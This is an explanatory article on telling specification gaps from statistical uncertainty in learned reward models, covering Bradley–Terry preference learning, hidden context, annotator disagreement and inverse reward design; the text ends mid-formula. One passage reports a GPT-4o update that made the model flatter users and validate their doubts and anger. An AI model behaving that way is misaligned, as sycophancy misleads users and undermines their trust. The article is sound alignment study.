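# Specification gaps and statistical uncertainty in AI alignment methods: how to tell them apart

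## Two ways a stated objective can be wrong

Developers of machine-learning systems usually choose an objective, a numerical score for how well the system is doing, instead of writing out the behaviour they want step by step. A training algorithm then adjusts the system until the score is good. Specification is the task of conveying to the system what its designers want. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, separate three levels of it: the ideal specification is what the designers want, the design specification is the objective they put into the system, and the revealed specification is the behaviour that results. For a robot that moves a mug, the ideal specification includes breaking nothing on the way. The design specification might be a formula that rewards speed, distance from other objects and the right final position. Such a formula is a proxy, an objective that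 is scored or optimized in place of the one people care about.

A proxy can be wrong because the developers measured the right thing with too few ratings or very noisy ones. This produces statistical uncertainty, which is doubt about a quantity the model already represents, caused by noisy or limited data. A proxy can also be wrong because of a specification gap, which means the stated or learned objective omits a consideration that matters to the people concerned. More data reduces statistical uncertainty but doesn't close a specification gap, so a small margin of error can give developers false confidence in the wrong objective.

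### Learning an objective from comparisons

Hand-written objectives have often failed. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) collect cases in which trained agents exploited flaws in a simulator or quit a game early to avoid losing points. They also point out that even writing a score for a household robot would be hard. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the hand-written score with one that a model learns from people's judgments.

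The version that became standard for chatbots goes back to OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Hired labelers wrote sample answers, and the developers trained a language model to imitate those answers. Labelers then ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt, and the developers used the rankings to train a reward model, which is a model trained on human or AI judgments to score outputs. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that the reward model would give its outputs high scores.

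Rankings and comparisons contain no scores, so something has to turn "A is better than B" into numbers. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which also serves in sports analytics and psychometrics, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) recount in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. It gives each reply a hidden reward r and sets

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

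If two replies have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-reward reply a 73% chance, and a lead of 4 gives it 98%. Training finds the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing. For this reason, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, advise interpreting a reward model only through the comparisons and rankings it implies. They also describe the usual safeguard in the last step, the KL penalty, which penalizes the trained policy (the language model, seen as a rule for choosing replies) for moving away from a reference policy. The distance is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

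### Noise, ignorance and the candidate set

Machine-learning researchers usually sort uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the data itself. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data or a better model could remove. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but looking up the word in a dictionary would remove the uncertainty only in the second.

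Hüllermeier and Waegeman then split the epistemic part in two, and this split matters more here than the original pair. A learning method searches the set of objectives it can represent, which papers call the hypothesis space. The first kind of uncertainty is about which objective in that set is best. With little data this is unclear, but a sound method will find the best one as data grows without limit. The second kind is about whether even the best objective in the set is any good. If the true objective lies outside the set, the set is misspecified, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that learning methods are normally built on the assumption that this doesn't happen.

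*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes what reward models learn in the limit of unlimited data. If some assignment of rewards reproduces the preference probabilities in the data, Bradley–Terry training recovers those probabilities. If none does, training converges on the closest match, with frequently compared pairs counting for more. Suppose 70% of raters prefer reply A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A. No assignment of rewards can reproduce these preferences, because they form a cycle. If all three pairs come up equally often, the best fit gives all three replies the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair, and collecting more comparisons does not change this.

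Modern reward models are large neural networks, which can represent nearly anything. Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that this kind of error essentially disappears for such flexible methods, if one takes the other assumptions for granted. In preference learning, the problem tends to lie in those other assumptions. A large network can represent a penalty for revealing someone's address, but if the labels never reflect such a penalty, nothing in training pushes the network towards it. Pukdee and colleagues prove a guarantee about the preferences in the data, whatever reasons the raters had for them.

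Researchers disagree about whether the error left by a misspecified model is aleatoric or epistemic. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* gives the example of a straight line fitted to a curved relationship. Some researchers call the remaining error aleatoric because no amount of data removes it, while others call it epistemic because a better model would. Collecting more data may therefore not reduce an error that someone has labelled "epistemic".

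### The two-reply example

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to reach a former colleague. Reply A gives the colleague's home address, and Reply B suggests writing to the colleague's employer. Reply A is slightly more helpful but much worse for privacy, and the raters' instructions mention only helpfulness.

| | Helpfulness | Privacy | True quality | What raters score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 8 | −5 | 3 | 8 |
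| Reply B | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

B is better by 4. The ratings favour A by 1.

Suppose individual ratings scatter around these values with a standard deviation of 1. With n ratings per reply, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is √(2/n). For 100 ratings per reply, that is 0.14, so A leads by about seven standard errors. For 10,000 ratings, it is 0.014, and A leads by about 71. The evidence that A rates higher is now overwhelming by any conventional test, but A is still the wrong reply. Developers are more likely to choose correctly with a small sample. With one rating per reply, noise puts B ahead about 24% of the time, and the developers choose correctly by luck. With ten ratings per reply, that chance falls to about 1%.

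Survey statisticians call this pattern the Big Data Paradox. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three American surveys with official vaccination counts. A survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overstated uptake by 17 percentage points in May 2021, yet its margin of error was too small to see on a chart. A more carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people was off by 4.2 points, and its error bars reflected its actual uncertainty. The researchers calculated that in April 2021 the Facebook survey was less informative than a simple random sample of ten people.

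The parallel is close but imperfect. The big surveys used the right question but an unrepresentative sample, so surveying everyone would have eliminated that error. But in the two-reply example, the developers could collect a helpfulness rating from every person alive and still pick A.

The usual warning signs would not appear either. Engineers often train an ensemble, several models for the same job, and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. Here every model would learn from the same helpfulness ratings and put A ahead, so this shared error would produce no disagreement. Pessimism, which means lowering an option's score in proportion to the uncertainty about it, would then subtract almost nothing. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty*, argue that many estimation methods neglect bias in this way.

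### The unlimited-data test

The example suggests a test to tell which fault is present, which is to ask how much of the error would remain with unlimited further data of the same kind, keeping the same question, sort of raters, inputs and model. Any error that would disappear is statistical uncertainty. In the two-reply example, the 0.14 would disappear, but the 5 points between the measured lead of 1 and the true deficit of 4 would remain.

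More data of the same kind may not remove a doubt that a different kind of data would, as Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. Young's example has a hidden bit, either 0 or 1. All the training data comes from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips unrelated to the bit, but the prediction that matters is in another region, where the label equals the bit. One observation from the second region would reveal the bit, while even a million more from the first would not help. Young concludes that whether data can remove a doubt depends on both the doubt and the data one may collect. Risk assessors seem to have worked this way for some time. According to *Machine Learning* (2025), they emphasize collecting different types of data, where others would run the same experiment for longer.

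Young's case also shows a limit of the test, because an error can persist under unlimited data without being a specification gap. The model includes the hidden bit from the start, and a correct calculation would leave it completely uncertain however much data was collected. The Facebook survey was also meant to measure the right quantity. When an error persists, it is therefore also necessary to check whether the objective represents the relevant consideration at all. In the two-reply example it does not, so the reported uncertainty shrinks towards zero while the error remains unchanged.

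Data is rarely all of one kind. A few raters will mark reply A down for the address whatever the instructions say. If each of them deducts the full 5 points, the average favours B only when they make up more than a fifth of all raters. Below that share, their objections look like random scatter.

### Where a consideration drops out

A consideration can be missing from the model's input. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context, meaning information that affects people's feedback but that the reward model never receives. They imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose developers ask customers which content they prefer. Most customers are well off and have no use for material on the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The reward model does not receive the customer's income, so the chatbot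 learns to omit the material for everyone, including the students who depend on it. In the data, this omission looks like noise, because people give different answers to cases that are identical in the model's input.

Something that matters can be missing from the question raters were asked, as privacy is in the two-reply example. This omission is the hardest to see from the data alone, because the ratings may still be consistent. The question can also change between training and testing. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to prioritize helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations.

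OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a commercial case. An update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, made it flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. Among other changes, the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. Offline evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version, but no evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update on the strength of the evaluation and trial results, then began withdrawing it three days later. A larger trial would presumably have shown with more certainty that users liked it. OpenAI calls its account of the causes an early assessment and blames a combination of changes, so the episode is better evidence of how the fault got through the release process than of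 what caused it.

Finally, the model may be unable to represent the consideration. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) give the example of a person who pushes a robot arm downwards because they want it to carry cups close to the table. None of the robot's candidate objectives includes a term for distance to the table. Standard methods assume that one of the candidates is right and use the push to infer which. An omission like this can show up as a poor fit between the candidates and what people do, but the researchers warn that a rich set of candidates may still fit the input tolerably well, so that the misfit looks like slight noise.

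Fixing one omission can create another. The developers in the two-reply example might ask raters only about privacy in a second batch, then pool the two batches. Unless the reward model's input also includes which question each rater answered, the question becomes hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues found this problem in a real dataset, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness.

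### Why the boundary moves

Once someone names a missing consideration and adds it to the candidate set, doubt about its weight becomes ordinary statistical uncertainty. Suppose quality is helpfulness plus w times privacy. Reply A then scores 8 − 5w and reply B scores 7, so A scores higher only if w is below 0.2. The true weight in the example is 1. An early estimate of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.2 would leave it unclear which reply is better, and further data would settle it. That data would have to be of a new kind, such as overall comparisons between replies that differ in privacy, because the old helpfulness ratings fit every value of w equally well.

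Such a repair can raise the reported epistemic uncertainty even as it improves the objective. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes of data points that overlap when the model uses one feature and separate cleanly when it uses two. Adding the second feature lets the model learn what had looked random, but the larger model needs more data to estimate well, so its epistemic uncertainty may be higher.

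Developers can be unsure about a weight without having probabilities for its possible values. Under Knightian uncertainty, which economists also call ambiguity, the possibilities are known but no single set of probabilities over them is justified. For example, the developers may know that privacy could count for little or a lot but have no basis for odds. Rules such as maxmin, which picks the option with the best worst case, are designed for this situation. Under unawareness, the decision maker has not thought of some relevant possibilities. If nobody on the team has thought of privacy, there is no w to be unsure about.

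## Finding out what disagreement between annotators means

When raters answer the same question differently, some may have been careless, or some may care about something the question leaves out. In pooled ratings, both can look like random scatter. Developers can often tell the two apart, but usually only if they plan for it when they collect the data.

### How training combines people who disagree

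In the Pell Grant example, income is hidden context, but the reward model must give each reply a single score, so training has to combine the answers of richer and poorer students. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry training ranks replies by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. A reply's Borda count is the average probability that an annotator prefers it to another reply. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a model that can give any reply any score.

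This way of combining answers ignores how much people care. Suppose 80% of the chatbot's users are well off and lose 1 point of benefit when a reply mentions the grant, while the other 20% are poorer and gain 20 points. On average, users gain 3.2 points. But only 20% of users choose the reply with the grant, so training puts its reward 1.39 below that of the alternative. The gap would be the same if the poorer students gained 2,000 points. In the two-reply example, Reply B comes out ahead in numerical ratings if just over a fifth of raters object, but comparisons put it ahead only if more than half do.

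Borda count can even go against a majority. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three replies in the order X, Y, Z, and 40% rank them Y, Z, X. X beats each of the others by 60% to 40%, but Y gets the highest reward because it wins 70% of its comparisons on average and X wins 60%. If the developers had left out Z, which nobody ranks first, X would have received the highest reward.

Hidden context is often harmless, though. If it adds the same sort of random variation to every reply, training still ranks replies by their average value to people. Training can fail to do so when hidden context matters much more for some replies than for others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Ordinary regression on numerical ratings can recover it, provided that people report their benefits accurately and on a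 common scale. The researchers don't treat the average as a safe ideal, since it can let a small group with extreme preferences decide the outcome.

### Measuring how much scores vary

The same researchers propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a distribution of scores for each reply. One version predicts a mean and a variance, and a categorical version assigns a probability to each score on a fixed list. A wide distribution suggests that people's opinion of the reply depends on something missing from the model's input. The distribution can stay wide even with unlimited data, so its width isn't a sign of scarce data.

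To summarize a whole dataset, they use a measure of explained variance:

r² = (variance of the mean scores across replies) / (that variance + the average variance within a reply)

If r² is close to 1, the text of the replies accounts for nearly all the variation in scores. The researchers attribute the remainder, 1 − r², to hidden context. They tested the measure on HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which raters judged replies for either helpfulness or harmlessness. Which of the two a rater was asked about is hidden context.

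| Training data | r², mean-and-variance version | r², categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Mixing the two kinds of judgment lowers r² in both versions, as expected. But the mixed data in one version has the same r², 0.53, as the harmlessness data alone in the other, so there is no general threshold for "too much hidden context". To interpret an r² value, developers would need to compare it with the value for a cleaner dataset of the same sort.

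Siththaranjan and colleagues also count random errors of judgment as hidden context, so a low r² may mean that raters care about different things or only that they made mistakes. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues point out in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) that the method also doesn't record who holds which view. Suppose half of the users like steps P and Q of a robot's task and dislike step R, and the other half have the opposite tastes. All three steps get the same wide distribution, so the distributions don't show that P followed by Q pleases only half of the users, while P followed by R gives every user one step they like. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues consider this unimportant for single chatbot replies but serious for tasks with several steps. Their method learns a set of reward functions or policies, which should include a good one for each group.

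### Why forced choices leave the cause open

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, study what comparisons can reveal about why annotators disagree, whatever reward model the developers use. They assume that each annotator has a stable outlook, which may include values, tastes or a particular reading of the instructions. Given two replies, an annotator has some probability of preferring the first, some probability of preferring the second, and some probability of having no strict preference, perhaps because the replies seem equally good or impossible to compare. Most interfaces still force a choice, and the paper assumes that an annotator without a preference picks at random.

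If a choice of the first reply counts as 1 and a choice of the second as −1, three quantities describe the answers to a question:

- **Average preference (μ)** is the mean answer across annotators. An even split gives 0.
- **Persistent disagreement (τ)** is the variance, across annotators, of each person's own average answer. It is 0 if everyone has the same tendencies and can't exceed 1.
- **Non-binary share (α)** is the proportion of responses that contain no strict preference.

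Preference datasets often consist of anonymous forced choices, which record the winning reply but not who chose it. The share of choices for the first reply is (1 + μ)/2, so we can calculate μ from the data. The data only limits the other two quantities, because any α up to 1 − |μ|, combined with any τ up to 1 − α − μ², would produce the same pattern of choices.

Suppose the choices split evenly. Every annotator may be wavering between the replies, in which case τ and α are both 0. Half may always choose the first reply and half the second, in which case τ is 1. Or nobody may have a preference, in which case α is 1. Developers might reasonably average out the wavering, offer different replies to people with different tastes, or replace a question that nobody can answer. Saravanan and colleagues prove that developers can't determine from anonymous forced choices which of these to do. For any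 two such cases, every test based on this data has an error rate of at least 50% in one of them, however large the sample.

It is also generous to assume that people without a preference pick at random. If they tend to click on whichever reply comes first, we can no longer recover even μ from the data. For example, if a fifth of responses reflect no preference and all of them go to the first reply, an even split among the rest becomes 60% to 40% in favor of the first reply.

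### Asking again and allowing no preference

Developers can recover τ by putting some questions to the same annotator twice. Under the model's assumptions,

(disagreement between different annotators) − (disagreement of annotators with themselves) = τ/2

The product of two answers is 1 if they agree and −1 if they differ, so the probability of disagreement is (1 − average product)/2. The average product is μ² for answers from two different annotators and μ² + τ for two answers from the same annotator, because that person's tendencies affect both answers. Subtracting the same-annotator disagreement rate from the different-annotator rate leaves τ/2.

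Suppose annotators choose between two replies. Different annotators disagree 50% of the time, and annotators disagree with their own earlier answer 10% of the time. The gap is 0.4, so persistent disagreement is 0.8. One population that fits these figures has two equal camps that favour different replies, with each annotator choosing their favourite about 95% of the time. Another has 40% who always choose the first reply, 40% who always choose the second and 20% who choose at random. In both populations, a reward model trained on the pooled choices would score the two replies equally, although most annotators firmly prefer one of them.

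Repeating questions can't show whether the 20% who choose at random are torn between the replies or have no preference. Developers can find out by letting annotators abstain, because the share who do is α. Abstentions alone would leave τ unknown, so developers need both repeated questions and an option to abstain to recover all three quantities. If they also want to distinguish ties from replies that people can't compare, they have to offer a separate option for each.

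In the two-reply example, suppose 70% of the choices favour Reply A. If 30% of raters always choose Reply B because of the address, different raters disagree 42% of the time and no rater disagrees with themselves, so τ is 0.84. If instead every rater chooses A with a probability of 70%, both disagreement rates are 42% and τ is 0. The anonymous data is the same in both cases. With repeats, the developers could tell whether there is a stable minority and, if so, ask its members why they chose B.

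### How many answers this takes

Suppose developers want to sort questions by whether τ and α are above or below chosen thresholds. Saravanan and colleagues calculate how much data is enough to sort every question correctly. Let Γ be the smallest distance between any true value and its threshold, Q the number of questions and δ the acceptable probability of making any mistake. Each question then needs at most:

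| Type of data | Sufficient number per question | Γ = 0.2, Q = 1, δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of answers from the same annotator | (32/Γ²) × ln(6Q/δ) | about 3,800 |
| Anonymous forced choices | (128/Γ²) × ln(6Q/δ) | about 15,300 |
| Answers with an option to abstain | (2/Γ²) × ln(6Q/δ) | about 240 |

Few projects could pay for thousands of answers about one pair of replies, but those numbers are worst-case guarantees, and the researchers' own simulation used much less data. It contained 360 artificial questions in three equal groups with the same average preferences: mostly random wavering, high persistent disagreement, and a high non-binary share. Each question had 512 anonymous choices, between 2 and 64 repeat pairs, and the same number of answers with an option to abstain as repeat pairs.

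With anonymous choices alone, accuracy stayed near chance. Adding repeats identified the questions with persistent disagreement but missed those with a high non-binary share, while adding abstentions did the reverse. Adding both identified all three groups. At the simulation's settings, the guarantee would require about 20,000 repeat pairs per question, but it covers getting every question right at once, while the simulation measured average accuracy. Even with 64 repeats, the standard error of τ for a single question is about 0.12, nearly as large as the distance between the low values of τ and the threshold. Because the simulation generated its answers from the model's assumptions, it checks the mathematics but not how well real annotators fit the model.

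Developers can check more cheaply by averaging over many questions, since the formula for τ also holds for averages. If the disagreement rates are again 50% and 10%, and the developers collect 1,000 pairs of answers from different annotators and 1,000 repeat pairs across many questions, the average τ has a standard error of about 0.04, assuming the pairs are independent. This would show how much of the disagreement in a dataset is persistent, but not which questions it comes from.

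### What breaks the repeat test

The formula assumes that, given an annotator's outlook, the two answers are independent. Annotators who remember and repeat their first answer violate this assumption, which makes persistent disagreement look larger than it is, sometimes much larger. Suppose every annotator chooses at random, so that τ is really 0, but 80% of them remember and repeat their first choice. Different annotators then disagree 50% of the time, while annotators disagree with themselves only 10% of the time. These are the same figures as in the case above, so the formula again gives 0.8.

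When developers repeat a question, they can wait first, mix it in with others and reverse the order of the replies. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two replies were, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay and in reverse order. They gave exactly the same overall rating on a five-point scale in 16 of 24 cases. Reversing the order also keeps someone who always clicks on the left-hand reply from seeming to have a stable preference. But if people change their minds during a long delay, they disagree with themselves more often and the estimate of τ comes out too low.

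Real preferences between chatbot replies may be rather unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlice choices. They preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. If the other 32% count as reversals, average persistent disagreement can't exceed 0.36, because different annotators disagree at most half the time in Saravanan and colleagues' model. Ten people are too few for a general estimate, but the result is a reason not to assume that disagreement reflects settled tastes. Slight preferences were less consistent than strong ones, and the researchers tested their models only on the strong ones.

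*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports larger swings in two existing datasets. In PRISM, which contains people's ratings of chatbot replies, one annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful requests are. For three pairs of requests that differed only in wording, annotators changed their ratings by more than 15 points out of 100 in 29% of cases.

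Removing inconsistent annotators can change the objective as well as the noise. In PluriHarms, annotators with below-median inconsistency gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Removing the highly inconsistent ones reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. Part of the difference in ratings could be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

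### Why annotators disagree in practice

A high τ shows that disagreement is stable, but not what it is about. To find that out, researchers have mostly read the contested cases themselves. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets with several annotators per question. Annotators disagreed about which reply was better in 39% and 24% of pairs, respectively, even after the researchers set aside cases with only ties or slight preferences. The researchers then sorted samples of these disagreements into ten causes, six of which are in the table. A single disagreement could have several causes.

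| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in the replies | 14% | 24% |

A task is underspecified when the prompt has several reasonable readings and the replies follow different ones. One user asked a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One reply described the server in the first person, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. More ratings would show more precisely how annotators split between the two readings, but the developers would still have to decide whether the chatbot should choose one, cover both or ask the user.

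Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. They have good evidence that disagreements have a variety of causes, but weaker evidence that the preferences are stable. They inferred the causes from the replies, and the researchers who sorted the disagreements by cause agreed with each other only moderately. An annotator who chose the shorter reply may always want short replies or may have been in a hurry that day, and the only way to tell is to ask the same annotator the question again.

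The same study tested whether reward models can detect contested pairs, using a score that equals 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. Standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, so they were often as decisive about contested pairs as about uncontested ones. The mean-and-variance method of Siththaranjan and colleagues scored 0.55 and 0.57 on the two datasets, but it identified the preferred reply only 53% and 57% of the time, compared with 65% to 68% for standard Bradley–Terry models. Zhang and colleagues' own versions scored between 0.58 and 0.65 with little or no loss of accuracy. Distributional models are therefore better than guessing for choosing which pairs a person should review, but they miss many of the contested ones.

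Annotators can also explain their disagreements directly. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, annotators reviewed part of their work while seeing their colleagues' answers. They corrected their errors and sorted the remaining disagreements. Some were not real disagreements, because both answers were correct, and others followed from an earlier disagreement about the same comment. The annotators could not attribute the rest to any of these causes. This kind of review is slow and exposes annotators to group pressure, but it can reveal reasons that their choices alone would not show.

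Annotators can disagree consistently without holding different values. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and easy to act on to a third. Each could apply their own meaning consistently, so repeated questions would show high persistent disagreement. Clearer instructions might remove that disagreement, but not the kind found in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026), where experts judged the safety of AI replies according to different clinical philosophies. Averaging those experts' scores could produce a standard that matches none of their philosophies. To tell a confusing instruction from a real conflict, developers can interview annotators or test whether rewriting the question reduces the disagreement.

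### Considerations that every annotator overlooks

All these methods need at least one annotator whose answers reflect the missing consideration. In the two-reply example, suppose that no annotator thinks about the colleague's privacy, or that those who do set it aside because the instructions mention only helpfulness. If all the annotators find A more helpful, they all choose it, choose it again a week later and see no reason to abstain, so τ and α are both 0. The developers would get the same figures if A were the better reply.

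## Testing whether any candidate objective explains the feedback

Comparing annotators can't reveal a consideration that none of them expresses. Some methods instead keep a probability distribution over many candidate objectives, and a few also check whether any candidate explains what people do. Researchers developed most of these ideas on small robot problems between 2016 and 2020, before chatbots trained on human feedback came into wide use.

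### Treating the stated objective as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Alice never thinks of lava, and the places where she tests the robot contain none. When the robot later meets lava, her reward function gives the lava an arbitrary value, so the robot may drive straight through it.

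Inverse reward design treats Alice's reward function as evidence about what she wants, not as the definition of it. The method assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that produce good behaviour in the environments they have in mind. If w stands for the true reward weights, then

P(stated reward | w) ∝ exp(β × true reward of the resulting behaviour in training)

where β measures how good the designer is at this job. Bayes' rule turns these figures into a probability for each possible w. Since the training environment has no lava, the weight on lava makes no difference to the true reward there. The probabilities for that weight therefore stay where they started.

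The same would happen in the two-reply example if the developers tested their chatbot only on questions where no reply could reveal anything private. Reply B is better whenever w, the weight on privacy, is above 0.2. Suppose the developers start by treating all values of w between −1 and 1 as equally likely. The probability that B is better is then 40% both before and after testing.

This uncertainty doesn't change the decision by itself. The average w is 0, so the expected scores are 8 for A and 7 for B, and A wins. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximizing expected reward always amounts to planning with the average weights. Their robot instead chooses the path that does best under the worst weights in a sample from the distribution. At w = 1, A scores 3 and B scores 7, so this rule picks B.

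The worst-case rule also needs a sensible reference point. If we measure scores relative to A, then A always scores 0 and B scores 5w − 1, which could be as low as −6, so the rule picks A. If we measure relative to B, then B always scores 0 and A could score as low as −4, so the rule picks B. The researchers tried several reference points to address this problem. The average behaviour from training worked best in their tests, and using it makes the robot stay close to what it did in training.

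They then compared their robot with one that followed the stated reward literally, on maps where 5% of the squares were lava. Their robot entered lava less often. It also coped better when two sensors whose readings had always matched in training gave conflicting readings, because it headed for a target where the readings matched. The researchers acknowledge that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold.

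### What the candidate set has to contain

In the simplest tests, the robot had a feature that indicated lava, and only its weight was unknown. In a harder version, the robot instead received 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. Lava produced unusual numbers, and some candidate reward functions penalized those numbers without changing the robot's behaviour in training. The robot could therefore avoid lava without a feature that indicated it.

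The robot did worse when the designer's reward relied on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, and so had no category for lava and sometimes labelled it as the target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method can't be expected to work unless the starting distribution gives some probability to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. For example, a weighted sum of a square's red, green and blue values has only three weights, so it generally can't give four kinds of terrain the right rewards.

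In the two-reply example, a model that reads the full text has candidate objectives that penalize home addresses. If the developers first reduce each reply to a helpfulness score, no candidate can penalize the addresses. Every candidate that values helpfulness then ranks A first, so even the worst-case rule picks A.

Candidate objectives can also include a feature in the wrong form. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, gives the example of an assistant that persuades people a little during training, with good results. If every candidate treats persuasion as good or bad in proportion to its amount, none can represent the view that a little is fine and a lot is not, so the learned objective will favour a great deal of it.

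### Estimating how well the best candidate fits

A robot can learn something false from good feedback when the true objective isn't among its candidates. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm away from their body. The robot's candidate objectives include distance to the table but not distance to people. The push happens to bring the arm closer to the table, so a robot using a standard method infers that the person wants it there. Keeping a full probability distribution over the candidates doesn't prevent this, because Bayes' rule only compares them with one another.

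In their 2020 paper, Bobu and colleagues add a test of whether any candidate is right. They start from a standard model of noisy choice, in which a person tends to choose paths with a low cost:

P(path | θ, β) = exp(−β × cost of the path under θ) / (sum of the same expression over all paths)

Here θ is a candidate objective, and β measures how reliably the person's choices follow it. If β is 0, the person chooses at random, and if β is very large, the person nearly always picks the lowest-cost path. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case with two options, β fixed at 1, and reward in place of negative cost.

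Most methods fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues infer it together with θ. After each demonstration, they multiply the probability of every pair (θ, β) by the probability of the demonstrated path under that pair, then rescale the results to sum to 1. Doubling all the costs and halving β would leave every prediction unchanged, so they also fix the overall size of θ to make values of β comparable.

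Suppose there are three possible paths and two candidate objectives.

| Path | Cost if only the table matters | Cost if only the laptop matters |
|---|---|---|
| Low over the table | 0 | 1 |
| Wide of the laptop | 1 | 0 |
| Far from the person's body | 1 | 1 |

The table objective explains a choice of the low path well, giving it a probability of 91% at β = 3, compared with 33% at β = 0. But if someone chooses the path far from their body, both objectives give that choice a probability of only 4.5% at β = 3, compared with 33% at β = 0. After three such demonstrations, the evidence favours β = 0 over β = 3 by about 400 to 1 under either objective.

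A low β for every candidate is a sign that none of them fits. It also keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing, because at β = 0 all candidates make the same predictions and the demonstrations leave their probabilities unchanged. In the cup-and-table case, no candidate includes distance to the table, so the downward push looks inefficient under all of them and β comes out low. The robot could then stop and ask what the person wants. Bobu and colleagues also suggest that some robots could disregard such corrections.

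### Tests on a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf to a table. The candidate objectives were 19 weightings of three features: efficiency, distance to the table and distance to a laptop. β could take nine values from 0.01 to 100.

| What people tried to do | Did the candidates include it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | High β for the right objective in 10 of 12 demonstrations |
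| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Low β for every candidate |
| The same, from another starting position | No | High β for avoiding the laptop in some demonstrations |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, correct from all 12 |

The third case is a missed gap. From the new starting position, some paths that kept the cup away from the person also kept it away from the laptop, so the robot had a plausible but wrong explanation. The fourth was nearly a false alarm. The robot's formula favoured lowering the cup to table height immediately, but most people lowered it gradually, so sensible demonstrations looked noisy.

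β can vary widely even when the right feature is available. In the laptop case, its most likely value was about 100 for one good demonstration but about 1 for all 12 together, because two people had passed too close to the laptop. A threshold that works for one person's demonstrations may therefore raise false alarms for demonstrations from a group.

Calculating the full distribution takes too long when someone is pushing a moving robot. For corrections, the researchers therefore used a shortcut:

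estimated β = k / (2λ × (effort of the push − least effort with the same effect))

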